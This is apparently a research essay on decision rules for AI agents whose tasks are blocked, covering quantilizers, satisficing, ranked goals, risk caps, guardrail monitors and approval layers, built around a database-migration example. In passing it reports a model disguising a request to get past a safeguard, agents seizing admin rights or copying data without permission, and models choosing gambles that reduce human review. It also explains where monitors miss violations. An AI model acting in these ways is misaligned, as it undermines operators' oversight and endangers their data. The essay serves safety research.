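The bound on a quantilizer's harm depends on how harmful its baseline is. In Anthropic's test of half-finished tasks, Mythos Preview was destructive in 0.3% of runs. With that baseline, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 could be destructive in up to 3%. MIRI notes that quantilizers behave poorly when ordinary actions already tend to have very good or very bad results. People may accept the high level of ordinary harm in that case only because equally large benefits balance it, and a quantilizer can multiply the harm without multiplying the benefits.

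Records of human behavior can also mislead when they omit the checks people made before acting. Suppose the engineers who forced migrations had first phoned a colleague to confirm that a backup existed, but the logs show only the command. Forcing was nearly harmless for them, but it isn't for an agent that copies the command without the phone call. The formula no longer applies, because it assumes that an action causes the same harm c(a) whether the engineers or the agent take it. The baseline has to include the checks as well as the actions.

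The protection also weakens when an agent quantilizes each decision separately. Suppose data is lost only when three safeguards are all off, and engineers switch each one off 1% of the time, independently of the others. They lose data once in a million tasks. An agent that quantilizes each decision with q = 0.1 may switch each safeguard off 10% of the time and lose data once in a thousand tasks, which is 1,000 times as often. Quantilizing once over complete strategies would limit the increase to 10 times, but it requires a baseline for complete strategies, and there are far fewer human examples of those to learn from.

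It is also unclear how to train such an agent. In a discussion on the newsletter of the research organization Forethought, a proponent of making AI systems risk-averse calls training a quantilizer an open problem. The proponent's own approach gives the agent diminishing returns from larger payoffs, which is compatible with maximizing expected utility.

### Robust satisficing

Policy analysts and engineers also use satisficing to make decisions when they don't trust their probabilities. In robust satisficing, they set an acceptable result, then choose the strategy that still achieves it under the widest range of errors in their estimates. Yakov Ben-Haim's info-gap decision theory and the Robust Decision Making method of Robert Lempert and colleagues at the RAND Corporation both include forms of this approach.

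In the database example, we can define a strategy's robustness as the largest h such that its result stays acceptable whenever each probability is within h of its estimate. The worst error for Force is underestimating p, the probability of environment 3. Force's average payoff is 10 − 110p, so it falls from 4.5 to 4 when p rises from 5% to about 5.45%. The worst error for Wait is overestimating the chance that the lock clears. That chance is estimated at 60%, and Wait's average payoff stays at 4 or more as long as the true chance is at least 40%.

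| Acceptable result | Error that Wait tolerates | Error that Force tolerates |
|---|---|---|
| Average payoff of at least 4 | 20 percentage points | 0.45 percentage points |
| Average payoff of at least 2 | 40 percentage points | 2.3 percentage points |
| At least a 50% chance of success | 10 percentage points | 45 percentage points |

Wait is far more robust when judged by payoff, which gives a designer a reason to prefer it even if both strategies look acceptable on the best estimates. But an agent following the rule would choose Force, which is more robust when judged by success alone.

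Planning for the worst probabilities in a set requires someone to say in advance how wrong the estimates might be. This rule instead requires someone to say what average payoff is acceptable. If that payoff is 0, Wait and Stop both meet the standard however wrong the estimates are, so the rule can't separate them. Mogensen and Thorstad point out that a satisficing rule can permit dominated options in this way, and suggest treating it as one requirement among several. A further rule can then exclude Stop.

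Mogensen and Thorstad examine how analysts apply the principle of aiming for a good enough result. In climate policy, Robalino and Lempert compared carbon taxes, subsidies for new technology, and a combination of both under 1,611 sets of assumptions about the economy and the climate. They looked for a policy with low regret under all of them, and found that the combination can beat a tax alone if people's preferences vary and wider adoption improves the new technology or teaches people more about it. Mogensen and Thorstad consider such methods too young to have a track record, so they ask whether the principle is convincing in itself.

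One argument for satisficing compares probability estimates to voters. Suppose the database agent considers every value of p from 1% to 10%, with environment 1 still at 60%. If each estimate votes for the strategy with the highest average, Wait gets 71% of the votes and Force gets 29%. But if Wait is replaced by three versions that differ in a small detail, and each is slightly the best under a third of the estimates that favored Wait, each version gets about 24% and Force wins. If each estimate instead approves every strategy that averages at least 4, all three versions of Wait get 100% approval and Force gets about 49%. Satisficing therefore avoids this vote-splitting, which would make the choice depend on how finely the options were divided.

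Aiming for a good enough result works only if the threshold is fixed. Robust Decision Making usually defines "acceptable" by regret, and regret changes when someone adds an option, as it did when the possibility of rebuilding the system made Force look better than Wait. Mogensen and Thorstad therefore prefer an absolute threshold, especially where catastrophes are possible. If nothing could have prevented a runaway greenhouse effect, no policy would have any regret, but the outcome would still be a catastrophe. They admit that this doesn't settle the case for satisficing, since other voting methods might do better and need no threshold.

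They also worry that the rule brings back the probabilities it was meant to avoid. To say that Force wins 29% of the votes, we had to give every value of p between 1% and 10% equal weight. If those weights are probabilities, the agent in effect believes that p is 5.5%, the average of the range, and could just maximize expected utility. A defender can answer that the estimates aren't competing guesses at one true probability, so weights on them aren't probabilities. Mogensen and Thorstad are unsure how many people this will persuade. The defender can't give this answer when an analyst counts possible futures instead of estimates, because exactly one of those futures will happen. For example, Force succeeds in two of our three environments, but that count means little unless the three are about equally likely.

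## How can safety limits be put ahead of the task?

An agent with a single threshold can make up for lost data with a higher success rate. A designer can prevent this by applying the safety limit before the agent considers the task at all:

1. Keep only the strategies that respect the limit in every environment considered possible.
2. Among those, choose one that no other dominates for the task.

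In the database example, where the limit is G ¬destroyed, this order leaves only Wait. Neither step uses payoffs or probabilities, so a mistake in those numbers can't make Force an option again.

To carry out the first step, a program starts with the set of all states in which the data is intact. It removes any state where every action the agent could take might lead outside this set, and repeats this until there are no more states to remove. Then it deletes any remaining action that could lead outside the set. In the database example, every state with intact data stays in the set because the agent can always report failure. However, the program deletes the option of forcing the migration at the deadline.

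The second step is ordinary best-effort synthesis with the remaining actions, so it always finds a strategy if the first step did not remove the starting state. Deleting an action also changes what counts as best effort. Before the deletion, success was still possible if the lock held at the deadline, so an agent that reported failure was not doing its best. With the action deleted, success is impossible in that situation, and the agent may report failure.

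### Counting an honest report as success

It may seem simpler to tell the agent that an honest report of failure is also a success. The goal becomes

(F migrated ∨ F reported) ∧ G ¬destroyed.

Wait and Stop both guarantee this goal and Force does not, so the yes-or-no goal no longer favors Force. But all winning strategies are now equally acceptable, including Stop, which never attempts the task. The backward computation from the first section even returns Stop, because reporting failure leads directly from the starting state to success.

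Muvvala and Lahijanian (2024), in *Admissibility Over Winning*, observed something similar in tic-tac-toe. No strategy guarantees a win, but some guarantee a win or a draw. A strategy chosen only for that guarantee need not try to win when the opponent blunders. They propose choosing, from the guaranteed strategies with the lowest worst-case cost, one that finishes at the lowest cost if the opponent cooperates. This works in tic-tac-toe because a win can end the game sooner than a draw. It would not help with the database, where giving up is the lowest-cost way to finish.

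The designer could instead count a report as success only if the lock still holds at the deadline. Of the three strategies, only Wait then guarantees the goal. In Anthropic's test of half-finished tasks, an agent similarly failed if it refused before finding a real obstacle. However, the designer has to list in advance every obstacle that justifies giving up. An agent that meets an unlisted one can't succeed by reporting it, so it again has a reason to try something drastic.

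### Ranking the goals

A ranking makes trying worthwhile without such a list. Suppose the designer sets two tiers:

- **Tier 1:** the agent migrates the database or reports failure, and no data is destroyed.
- **Tier 2:** the agent migrates the database, and no data is destroyed.

*LTLf Adaptive Synthesis for Multi-Tier Goals in Nondeterministic Domains* defines an adaptive strategy for goals arranged in tiers, where any course of events that satisfies one tier also satisfies the tiers below it. Whatever has happened so far, the agent guarantees the highest tier it can. It also keeps the highest further tier possible that it can without giving up that guarantee.

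At the start, the agent can guarantee tier 1 and might reach tier 2. Stop rules out tier 2 and Force puts tier 1 at risk, so the agent chooses Wait. If the lock clears, the agent can guarantee tier 2, so it must migrate the database. If the lock still holds at the deadline, the agent can't pursue tier 2 without risking tier 1, so it reports failure.

The paper's example is a cleaning robot in a circular building. The robot should clean Office D (the lowest tier), preferably also Lab II (the second tier), and ideally Lab II first. The lab lies behind gates that the building manager may close at any time, which could trap the robot inside. An adaptive robot reaches Office D through the open offices, cleans it, and then cleans the lab if the gates are still open. A robot that does its best for the lowest tier alone may clean Office D and stop there. One that does its best for the second tier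 alone may go to the lab first and get locked in. These two failures resemble Stop and Force.

To compute an adaptive strategy, a program first solves an adversarial game and a cooperative game for each tier. Then, for each pair of tiers, it finds the states from which the agent can guarantee the lower tier while keeping the higher one possible. It adds a state to this set if the agent has an action that might lead into the set and that keeps the lower tier guaranteed whatever the environment does.

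(The condition printed in the paper is stricter. If a response leads outside the set, it must make the higher tier impossible altogether. This would exclude the starting state of the database example, because at the deadline a forced migration could still reach tier 2. The program would then fall back on any strategy that guarantees tier 1, which could be Stop.)

The number of games grows with the square of the number of tiers. Five tiers, for example, require ten pairs. Otherwise, the problem is in the same computational complexity class as ordinary synthesis. The paper proves these results but reports no experiments.

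### Objectives that do not form a ladder

Many sets of objectives can't be ordered so that each objective includes the one before. Cao and colleagues handle these sets by giving each objective a value. Their max-guarantee method commits in advance to particular objectives, while max-observation counts whatever the agent achieves in the worst case.

A third method, incremental max-observation, recalculates after every event. Suppose the robot with five rooms to visit has just been to Room 2. It can go on to Room 3, or take another route that leads to Rooms 4 and 5. Both choices are equally good when judged from the start, because the environment could have sent the robot down a branch where it could visit only two rooms. But now that the robot has reached Room 2, the second choice guarantees three rooms in total, so the incremental method requires it.

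In the database example, this method requires the agent to migrate the database once the lock has cleared, but not to wait and see whether it clears. Stop satisfies the definition because an agent following it never reaches a history from which it could guarantee more. An adaptive strategy for ranked goals must also keep the higher tier possible, which excludes Stop.

Values alone also don't give a safety limit priority. If intact data is worth 1 and three minor objectives are worth 0.4 each, a strategy that achieves all three and loses the data scores 1.2, more than one that only keeps the data safe. Cao and colleagues offer a way around this. The designer can name a set of objectives that the agent must guarantee, and the program then maximizes the value of the rest. With the data in that set, no number of minor objectives can outweigh it. (The designer has to phrase the limit as "the task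 ends with the data intact". The method counts an objective as achieved once any initial part of a run satisfies it, and "no data is destroyed" is already true after the first step.)

Cao and colleagues tested their methods on 1,145 unrealizable specifications from an annual synthesis competition, each with 2 to 50 objectives. On a laptop with a 300-second limit per problem, max-guarantee solved 1,060 of them, basic max-observation solved 1,005, and two versions of the incremental method solved 1,006 and 1,008.

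Counting objectives as they are achieved is slower because there can be many ways to achieve enough of them. For instance, there are 4,845 ways to choose 16 objectives out of 20. The benefit was also rare in these tests, since max-observation guaranteed a higher value than max-guarantee on only 16 problems.

### Robots that hope

Muvvala and Lahijanian propose "admissibly rational" strategies for robots that work beside people. The robot follows the first of these instructions that it can:

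1. Guarantee the task.
2. Make sure that the task never becomes impossible, and keep some way of completing it.
3. Assume that the person won't ruin the task, and plan for the worst of what the person might otherwise do.

The test used a robot that had to dry a block and then arrange the blocks in one of two ways, while a person could move them around. At first, the person could put the block permanently out of the robot's reach, so the second instruction was impossible to follow. The robot went for the block because it could still succeed if the person left the block alone. Once it held the block, it could put it somewhere that kept the task possible and wait for a chance to finish.

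The game had 22,545 states. Finding the strategies for the second instruction took 0.29 seconds, while each of the other three computations took between 13 and 25 seconds. So checking that a strategy avoids a bad outcome added very little to the total computation time.

Muvvala and Lahijanian call the second kind of strategy "safe" only in the sense that the robot never makes its own task impossible. In the database example, neither action at the deadline is safe in this sense, because reporting failure ends the task and forcing the migration may destroy the data. The agent then follows the third instruction, assumes forcing will work, and forces the migration. Muvvala and Lahijanian warn that hopeful strategies can be overly optimistic. A designer who wants to protect the data has to delete the forcing action first.

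### Expected and exceptional environments

A designer can also rank environments instead of goals. *Synthesizing Strategies under Expected and Exceptional Environment Behaviors* (Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot that has to get from the lobby to the roof. It starts beside the main elevator, its battery lasts 20 steps, and the service elevator is 11 steps away. Normally the main elevator arrives within 5 steps, but in exceptional cases one of the elevators is broken.

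If the robot waits at the main elevator until its battery runs out, it always succeeds in normal conditions but never when that elevator is broken. If it goes straight to the service elevator, it is no longer guaranteed to succeed in normal conditions. Waiting between 5 and 8 steps before leaving keeps the guarantee and still gives the robot a chance if the main elevator is broken.

Aminof and colleagues prove that if some strategy guarantees the goal in the expected environments, then at least one such strategy also does its best when exceptional environments are included. A follow-up, *Synthesizing Best-effort Strategies under Multiple Environment Specifications* (Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2021), extends the result to any chain of assumptions in which each allows everything the previous one did and possibly more. The problem remains in the same complexity class as ordinary synthesis.

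One example is a driver halfway up a snowy road. If the road is clear, the driver can carry on. If it may be slippery, and trying again after a slip leaves the car stuck, carrying on even after a slip is no longer best effort. Driving until the first slip and then going home for snow tires is best effort under both assumptions.

The result covers only one goal under different assumptions, so it doesn't show that safety and the task can be combined in the same way. The best-effort strategies for the limit G ¬destroyed are Wait and Stop, while the only one for the goal F migrated is Force. No strategy is best-effort for both, so someone has to decide which comes first. Ranking environments doesn't settle this. If environment 1 is expected and the other two are exceptional, Wait and Force both guarantee a migration there, and best effort over all three environments then selects Force.

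### A floor for the worst case

When probabilities are available, the agent can use them in the second step. *Meet Your Expectations With Guarantees* (Bruyère, Filiot and colleagues, 2013) studies strategies that guarantee a minimum result in the worst case and also have a good average. In the database example, requiring a minimum of 0 excludes Force. Of the two remaining strategies, Wait has the better average, 6 compared with 0.

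The main example is a commuter who must reach work within 60 minutes. Driving takes 33 minutes on average but can take more than an hour in heavy traffic. Cycling always takes 45 minutes. The commuter can also try the train and, after three delays in a row, go home and cycle. This plan takes about 37.5 minutes on average and never more than 58, so it is faster on average than cycling and always meets the limit.

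*Expectations or Guarantees?* (Bruyère, Filiot and colleagues, 2014) describes a two-step method for problems like this one. First, the program adds the time used so far to the description of each state and keeps only the states from which the commuter can still be sure of arriving on time. Then it minimizes the average travel time within those states. Computing time grows with the value of the time limit, and because the problem is NP-hard, a much faster general method is unlikely.

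A designer can't separate the two steps in this way when the limit is a minimum long-run average, such as a machine's output per hour. Bruyère and colleagues have the agent pursue the best average for a while, check its running total, and then play safe long enough to make up any shortfall. In suitable parts of the game, this brings the average as close as desired to the best one possible without the minimum. The method works because later gains cancel earlier losses. It wouldn't protect a database, because later successes can't restore destroyed data.

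### A cap on the probability of harm

Bruyère and colleagues call their strategies "strongly risk averse", because they exclude bad outcomes whatever their probability. *Sure-almost-sure and Sure-limit-sure Window Mean Payoff in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) describes milder variants, in which the agent must reach the required result only with a given probability while maximizing its average. For the database, a designer might require that

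P(data destroyed) ≤ 0.01.

Force destroys data 5% of the time, so a 1% cap excludes it. With the original payoffs, the agent then chooses Wait.

If the agent counts only success, it has a reason to use its whole risk allowance. The mixture described earlier, which uses Force one time in five, uses all of it and raises the success rate from 60% to 67%. Forbidding random choices would prevent this here, but an agent with more options might find one that carries just under a 1% risk.

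The designer also has to specify when the agent checks the risk against the cap and how many tasks the cap covers. Force meets a 10% cap if the agent calculates the risk at the start, when it is 5%, but exceeds it if the agent calculates the risk at the deadline with the lock still in place, when it is 12.5%. If the cap applies to each task separately, small risks can still add up over many tasks, as they do when an agent ignores tiny probabilities.

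A cap also depends on accurate probabilities. *Non-Zero Sum Games for Reactive Synthesis* (2015) points out that a strategy planned for the environment's expected behavior guarantees nothing if the statistics are unreliable. Even with representative records, the agent would need 299 forced migrations without a loss to be 95% confident that the true loss rate was below 1%. A floor for the worst case doesn't require such records, but it does require a complete list of what can happen.

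### One chance in a million

If the limit has absolute priority, the agent can never choose Force, even if forcing destroys data in only one task in a million. Over a million tasks, the agent would give up about 400,000 migrations to save one database on average. Few operators would want that if the lost data were worth only ten migrations, as our payoffs imply.

As with maximin, any chance that an ordinary migration corrupts the data would also exclude Wait and leave only Stop. An agent that first minimizes the probability of harm, and uses the task only to break ties, behaves the same way. A small cap solves both problems because the agent can accept any option whose risk is within the cap, then choose among those options based on the task.

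Supporters of an absolute limit can reply that it should apply to actions instead of outcomes. The rule "Never force a lock without authorization" still allows an ordinary migration with a tiny risk of corruption. It forbids forcing a lock even when that risk is one in a million, but the operator can authorize it in a particular case. I think an absolute limit is better written this way, because an agent can obey a rule about its own actions as long as some permitted action is available. However, the agent might cause the same harm through an action the rule doesn't mention.

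### When no strategy guarantees the limit

If the disks may fail, as in the earlier example, no strategy guarantees G ¬destroyed, so the first step leaves no strategies to choose from. The advice from Bloem and colleagues never to give up also applies to the limit. Wait and Stop keep the data safe in environments 1, 2 and 3, but Force only in 1 and 2, so Force is dominated with respect to the limit. Wait and Stop remain for the second step, where the agent chooses Wait. Maximin could not exclude Force here.

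But an agent that does its best to satisfy a limit may pursue it as recklessly as any other goal. Suppose the agent could copy the whole database to an outside server without permission. The data would then also survive the disk failure, so copying it would dominate Wait with respect to the limit, and the agent would have to make the copy before considering the migration. Limits on the agent's own actions, such as "Do not destroy data", avoid this problem too, because they don't require the agent to protect the data from everything else.

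A designer can also give the agent fallback limits. For example, the designer might rank "no data is lost" above "at most an hour's work is lost". The agent would guarantee the first limit whenever it could, and otherwise try to guarantee the second.

A limit can also fail because the environment breaks an assumption behind the guarantee. *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation* (Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel, 2026) studies how to repair a specification after this happens. In the paper's version of the arbiter, which shares one line between two clients, the arbiter must never grant access while it is locked. The specification assumes that nobody ever locks it, so the guarantees no longer hold once somebody does.

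An earlier repair method dropped both the assumption and the rule against granting access while locked, just when that rule became relevant. Georgescu and colleagues instead weaken the assumption, requiring only that the arbiter always becomes active again eventually, which preserves every guarantee. Their method found repairs that kept all the original guarantees in each of their five case studies. *Adaptive Strategies for GR(1) Games* (Krishna, Mallik and Suman, 2026) proposes that an agent can also prepare a separate strategy for each set of assumptions and switch between them as it observes the environment.

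### Limits that nobody wrote down

Putting a limit first protects only what the limit covers. Suppose again that the agent could take administrator rights and use them to clear the lock safely. This destroys no data and succeeds in all three environments, so it dominates Wait. If the only limit is G ¬destroyed, the two-step rule requires the agent to take the rights, even without permission.

The designer can add a limit on permissions but will still miss other risks, such as a forced migration breaking the billing system. Broad limits help because they cover many harms at once. An agent that may use only the permissions it was given, and must ask before doing anything irreversible, would avoid most of the damage in these examples even if nobody had thought of the billing system. It would also interrupt its operator more often and leave some harmless tasks unfinished.

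Quantilizers offer some protection against harms nobody has named, because they keep the agent close to ordinary behavior. A designer can combine them with explicit limits by removing forbidden actions from the baseline before the agent quantilizes. In the earlier example, engineers used Force 1% of the time. If the designer removes Force, the agent never forces the migration, whatever the value of q. Every other action becomes slightly more likely in the baseline, so the bound on each remaining kind of harm rises by only about 1%.

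## Can these criteria be applied to language-model agents?

The database example is easy to analyze because we listed three strategies, three environments and a payoff for every outcome. A language-model agent starts with some tools and a request in ordinary language. It can write almost any command, so nobody can list its strategies. It has no complete model of what its commands might do. Its objective comes partly from its instructions and partly from its training, so there is no single statement of it to check.

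The criteria differ in how much of this they need:

| Criterion | What someone has to write down |
|---|---|
| Best effort | The available strategies, the possible environments and a goal |
| Maximin | The available strategies, the possible environments and a payoff for each outcome |
| Expected utility | Everything maximin needs, plus probabilities |
| Satisficing | A threshold, and a way to estimate whether a given strategy reaches it |
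| Safety limit first, as a rule about actions | The forbidden actions |

*Agentifying Agentic AI* (Dignum and Dignum, 2025) contrasts language-model agents with older designs that stored an agent's beliefs, goals and commitments explicitly, so that a program could check actions against goals and work out when to give up. An older agent looking for a flight from Amsterdam to Paris could try every route within a set corridor and then stop, instead of booking a trip via Rome. However, a language-model agent that has to arrange a meeting with someone who is unavailable might arrange one with somebody else.

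One proposal is to build the agent in the older way and use a language model only for the practical details of each step, while the surrounding program checks the result. The proposal includes no experiments, and someone still has to write down the goals. Other researchers have tried to supply the missing pieces separately.

### Checking an agent from outside

In their work on strategy spaces, Aminof and colleagues treat agents as black boxes. A manager specifies which strategies each agent may use, without needing to know how the agent makes decisions. Enforceᵥ(φ, Θ) is the set of all strategies with which agent v guarantees φ, provided the other agents use strategies from the sets in Θ. The manager can also represent one agent's wrong assumptions about another.

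Nobody can observe a strategy directly, only the events it leads to. The method therefore converts each set of permitted strategies into the set of event sequences those strategies could produce. To verify the whole system, a program checks that every sequence the agents could produce together meets an overall requirement, such as "no data is destroyed". The result holds whichever permitted strategies the agents use.

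The "guardrail problem" is to detect when an agent leaves its permitted set. For example, suppose that a migration agent works alongside a backup program, and both move simultaneously in each round. The agent must never force the migration in a round without a backup. It may assume that the program makes a backup in the round after every request. With X meaning "in the next round", the specifications are:

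α₁ = Enforce₁(G(force → backup), α₂)

α₂ = Enforce₂(G(request → X backup))

Here are three possible histories:

| Round 1 | Round 2 | Who broke its specification? |
|---|---|---|
| Agent requests a backup | Agent forces, program makes a backup | Nobody |
| Agent requests nothing | Agent forces, program happens to make a backup | The agent |
| Agent requests a backup | Agent forces, program makes no backup | The program |

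In the second history the data is safe, but the agent couldn't have known it would be. Any strategy that forces the migration at this point would also have done so if the program had made no backup, so no strategy in α₁ fits the history. The guardrail therefore catches an agent that took a forbidden risk and was lucky, which matches the earlier definition of recklessness.

To build the guardrail, a program constructs an automaton for the courses of events that permitted strategies could produce, then marks every state from which no such course can continue. If the history reaches a marked state, the agent's last move was the violation.

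Building the guardrail takes doubly exponential time in the worst case, and the automaton can be doubly exponential in size. Deciding whether even a single history breaks a specification is 2EXPTIME-complete. For the empty history, this means deciding whether any permitted strategy exists, which is already as hard as ordinary synthesis. Once the automaton exists, checking a history takes time proportional to the history's length.

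This kind of monitoring misses some violations. For example, an agent with no deadline can put off the migration forever without triggering an alarm. As the third history in the table shows, once the program has failed to make a backup, the agent can also force the migration as often as it likes without violating α₁, which applies only if the program behaves as assumed. Ordinary synthesis had the same problem with the 101st plane.

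For a language-model agent, someone also has to decide which real commands count as "force". In one of Anthropic's incidents, a model disguised a request after a safeguard blocked it. A guardrail that failed to recognize the disguised command would have detected no violation. Aminof and colleagues prove results about the logic but do not test it on working agents.

### Best effort in a business process

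*Formal Foundations of Agentic Business Process Management* applies these ideas to companies. If no combination of strategies guarantees all the agents' goals, the designer uses best-effort strategies instead, which always exist in this setting.

In its main example, a traveler submits an expense claim and labels the trip "customer-facing" or "internal". An expense handler checks the documents for customer-facing trips, and a manager approves or rejects internal ones. The traveler's goal is to get the claim approved.

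Suppose each agent chooses its own strategy and expects the others to pursue their goals. If they all insist on guarantees, there may be no consistent set of strategies, or several with no clear way to choose between them. There is a single largest solution if they all use best effort, and a program can find it by repeatedly removing dominated strategies. In that solution, the traveler labels well-documented trips customer-facing and poorly documented ones internal. The handler might permanently reject a poorly documented claim, while the manager might still approve it.

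The traveler's choice doesn't depend on what kind of trip it was. The process can't verify the label, and the goal is only to get approval, so a best-effort agent may label trips falsely. A designer could prevent this by requiring honest labels before considering the goal.

Guardrails also work with best-effort strategies, but they enforce whatever goal the designer chose. If the database agent's goal is F migrated, Force is its only best-effort strategy, so the guardrail would raise an alarm when the agent reported failure at the deadline. If the designer put the safety limit first, the guardrail would raise an alarm when the agent forced the migration. The paper proves complexity bounds similar to those above and reports no experiments.

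### Language models that write the environment model

A language model could write the environment model when nobody has time to model every task by hand. *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues, 2026) tested whether five language models could turn written descriptions into formal games with players, states, actions and probabilities. For nine small games, the researchers compared the results with reference versions they had written.

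Of 135 attempts at these games, 134 produced a model that ran and was internally consistent, but only 28 matched the reference exactly. The average score for structural agreement was 0.37 out of 1. The most common errors were the wrong number of final states, extra states and extra transitions. In one game, Claude Opus 5 added bids that the description ruled out, and its model grew to 101 states.

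Four of the five language models left things out more often when situations were open-ended. The language models also differed in whether they included chance. In one comparison, ten of the 11 valid models Opus 5 produced included random events, but only one of GPT-5.6 Sol's 11 did.

Both kinds of error could affect the database agent. If its model leaves out environment 3, Force appears to succeed every time. Best effort, maximin and expected utility would all choose it, even with the safety limit put first. If its model adds an unavoidable disk failure, maximin may no longer exclude Force, as in the earlier example.

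The results show that a model that runs correctly may still describe the wrong task. But a model can also differ from the reference without being wrong. For example, splitting one state into two can lower the score without changing which action is best. Djaffal and colleagues did not measure how the errors affected an agent's plans, so we don't know how many of the inexact models would have led to bad decisions.

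### Language models that propose strategies

A language model can also suggest a strategy for a separate program to check. *A Neuro-Symbolic Approach to Strategy Synthesis for Strategic Logics* (Aruta, Malvone and colleagues, 2026) tests this with strategies written as short lists of rules, such as "if the lock is clear, migrate; otherwise wait". The number of possible lists grows exponentially with their permitted length, which makes an exhaustive search slow. Instead, the open model Qwen3-32B proposes a strategy and a checker tests whether it guarantees the goal. If it doesn't, the model can get feedback and try once more.

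The system gave the right result on 92% of 1,411 tasks, including some where it correctly proposed nothing because no winning strategy existed. In 41 cases it proposed a strategy that the checker rejected. In another 72 it proposed nothing although a strategy seemed to exist, but some of these answers may have been right, because the test for whether a strategy existed ignored the limit on its length. The researchers left out 51 tasks where the model's answer was cut off. Counting these as errors would lower the success rate to about 89%.

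Other errors during prompt development included answers in the wrong format, misread goals, missing default rules and strategies that were too long. The system handled tasks with up to 50 states in about 200 seconds, whereas an older tool ran out of time at 14 states. On the smallest tasks, the older tool took 0.8 seconds and the system took 70.

An incorrect proposal does no harm here because the system accepts only strategies that pass the check. But the check requires guaranteed success, so no strategy for F migrated could pass. The result also applies only to the formal model, so Force would pass if that model omitted environment 3.

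### How language models choose between gambles

Researchers can measure how a model behaves when it is given the probabilities, even if it has no written objective. In *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (2026), Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues offered language models a choice between a sure amount and a gamble with two equally likely outcomes. In one test, the gamble paid 20 tokens or nothing, and the sure amount varied from 5 to 15. A risk-neutral model switches to the sure amount at about 10 tokens, and a cautious one switches at a lower amount.

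OpenAI's newer full-size models are closer to risk-neutral. The switching point was 7.57 tokens for GPT-4.1, 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. The last figure counts as neutral because the offers rose in whole tokens. But models that look neutral in this test can be more cautious when the stakes are higher. As the gamble's average value rose from $10 to $10 million, GPT-5.6 Sol went from neutral to giving up about 8% of that value to avoid the risk. Over the same range, the share Claude Sonnet 5 gave up rose from 10% to 24%.

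The researchers also used realistic scenarios. In one, an AI system could either make a fixed share of decisions without human review or take a gamble with equal chances of 80% and 10%. In one reply, Gemini 3.8 Flash calculated that the gamble averaged 45% and chose it over a fixed 34%. Claude Opus 5 chose a fixed 14% over the gamble, reasoning that human review catches errors and that independence isn't something to maximize.

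Most of the newer models behaved more like Gemini. Older models could usually calculate the averages too, but they were more likely to decide based on the details of the situation instead. Among replies that chose the option with the higher average, the share that ignored the scenario rose from 35% for GPT-4o to 93% for GPT-5.6. This could be dangerous if the numbers leave out a harm that the description mentions. For example, a database agent given a score for completed migrations but only a sentence about protecting the data might base its calculation on the score and ignore the sentence.

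Opus 5's choices depended more on the situation, but also more on how the offers were presented. Its switching point moved by about 1.5 tokens depending on whether it saw the offers together or separately, while those of three other leading models did not change. The paper's text calls Opus 5 the most stable, but the paper's figures measure variation, so they show the opposite. Its successor, Opus 5.5, often refused to answer. In the scenario about human review, it refused 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% when the sure option came first.

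These tests vary the size of the payoffs but always use 50% probabilities, so they don't show how a model would treat a small chance of destroying data. Mikaelson and colleagues acknowledge this, and have not yet tested whether choices between gambles predict behavior such as cheating on a task.

A 2024 proposal by Hayley Clatterbuck and colleagues is to match an agent's attitude to risk to that of its user. An agent managing someone's savings would then take as much risk as that person would want. This makes sense when the user bears the losses, but a user who likes taking risks may be willing to endanger customers' data. The designer would still need to set limits that apply whatever the user's attitude.

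### Acting, escalating or aborting

Another approach is to leave the language model as it is and add a layer that decides whether its proposed actions may go ahead. Duffey (2026), in *Admissibility Alignment*, describes a layer that simulates each candidate strategy many times. It estimates how often the strategy breaks a constraint and how large the average loss is in the worst few percent of runs. An organization sets a maximum for both numbers. The layer then chooses one of three responses:

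- **Act:** use the permitted strategy with the highest expected utility.
- **Escalate:** refer the decision to a person if the proposed strategy is not permitted but escalating is.
- **Abort:** otherwise, do nothing.

Duffey calls a strategy "admissible" if it stays within the organization's limits. In game theory, a strategy is admissible if no other strategy dominates it. The two meanings conflict in the database example. A 1% cap on lost data would forbid Force, which is undominated on payoffs, but permit Stop, which is dominated by Wait.

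With that cap, the layer would block a forced migration at the deadline and refer the decision to the operator, who may know whether a backup exists. If nobody can answer in time, the agent has to report failure.

Duffey tests the idea only in a small simulation. A system runs for 20 steps, with a 2% chance at each step that conditions become permanently bad. An aggressive strategy breaks the constraint in 7.8% of runs and a conservative one in 2.0%. But the conservative strategy also has a slightly higher average payoff (8.87 compared with 8.75), so an expected-utility maximizer would choose it without the extra layer. Duffey describes another case in which the layer changes the decision, but gives no figures.

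The layer also can't detect a danger that its simulator leaves out.

### From small models to working agents

None of these studies had a language-model agent do real work under any of the criteria. The guardrails and the business-process method are mathematical results, and Duffey's layer has run only in a toy simulation. The other three studies used language models, but only to write formal models, solve formal games and answer questions about gambles.

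Rules about individual actions are the closest to practical use because they don't require a list of strategies or a complete model of the environment. AI companies already have safeguards that block some commands, although an agent may look for a way around them. Best effort, maximin and expected utility need much more information, which language models can't yet be relied on to write down correctly.

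Researchers could test a decision layer directly by giving the same agent a set of blocked tasks with and without it. They could count how often the agent did damage, how often it gave up on a task it could have finished, and how often it asked for help unnecessarily. Some tasks should contain a danger missing from the layer's model, because a layer that works only when its model is complete would give an operator little protection in practice.
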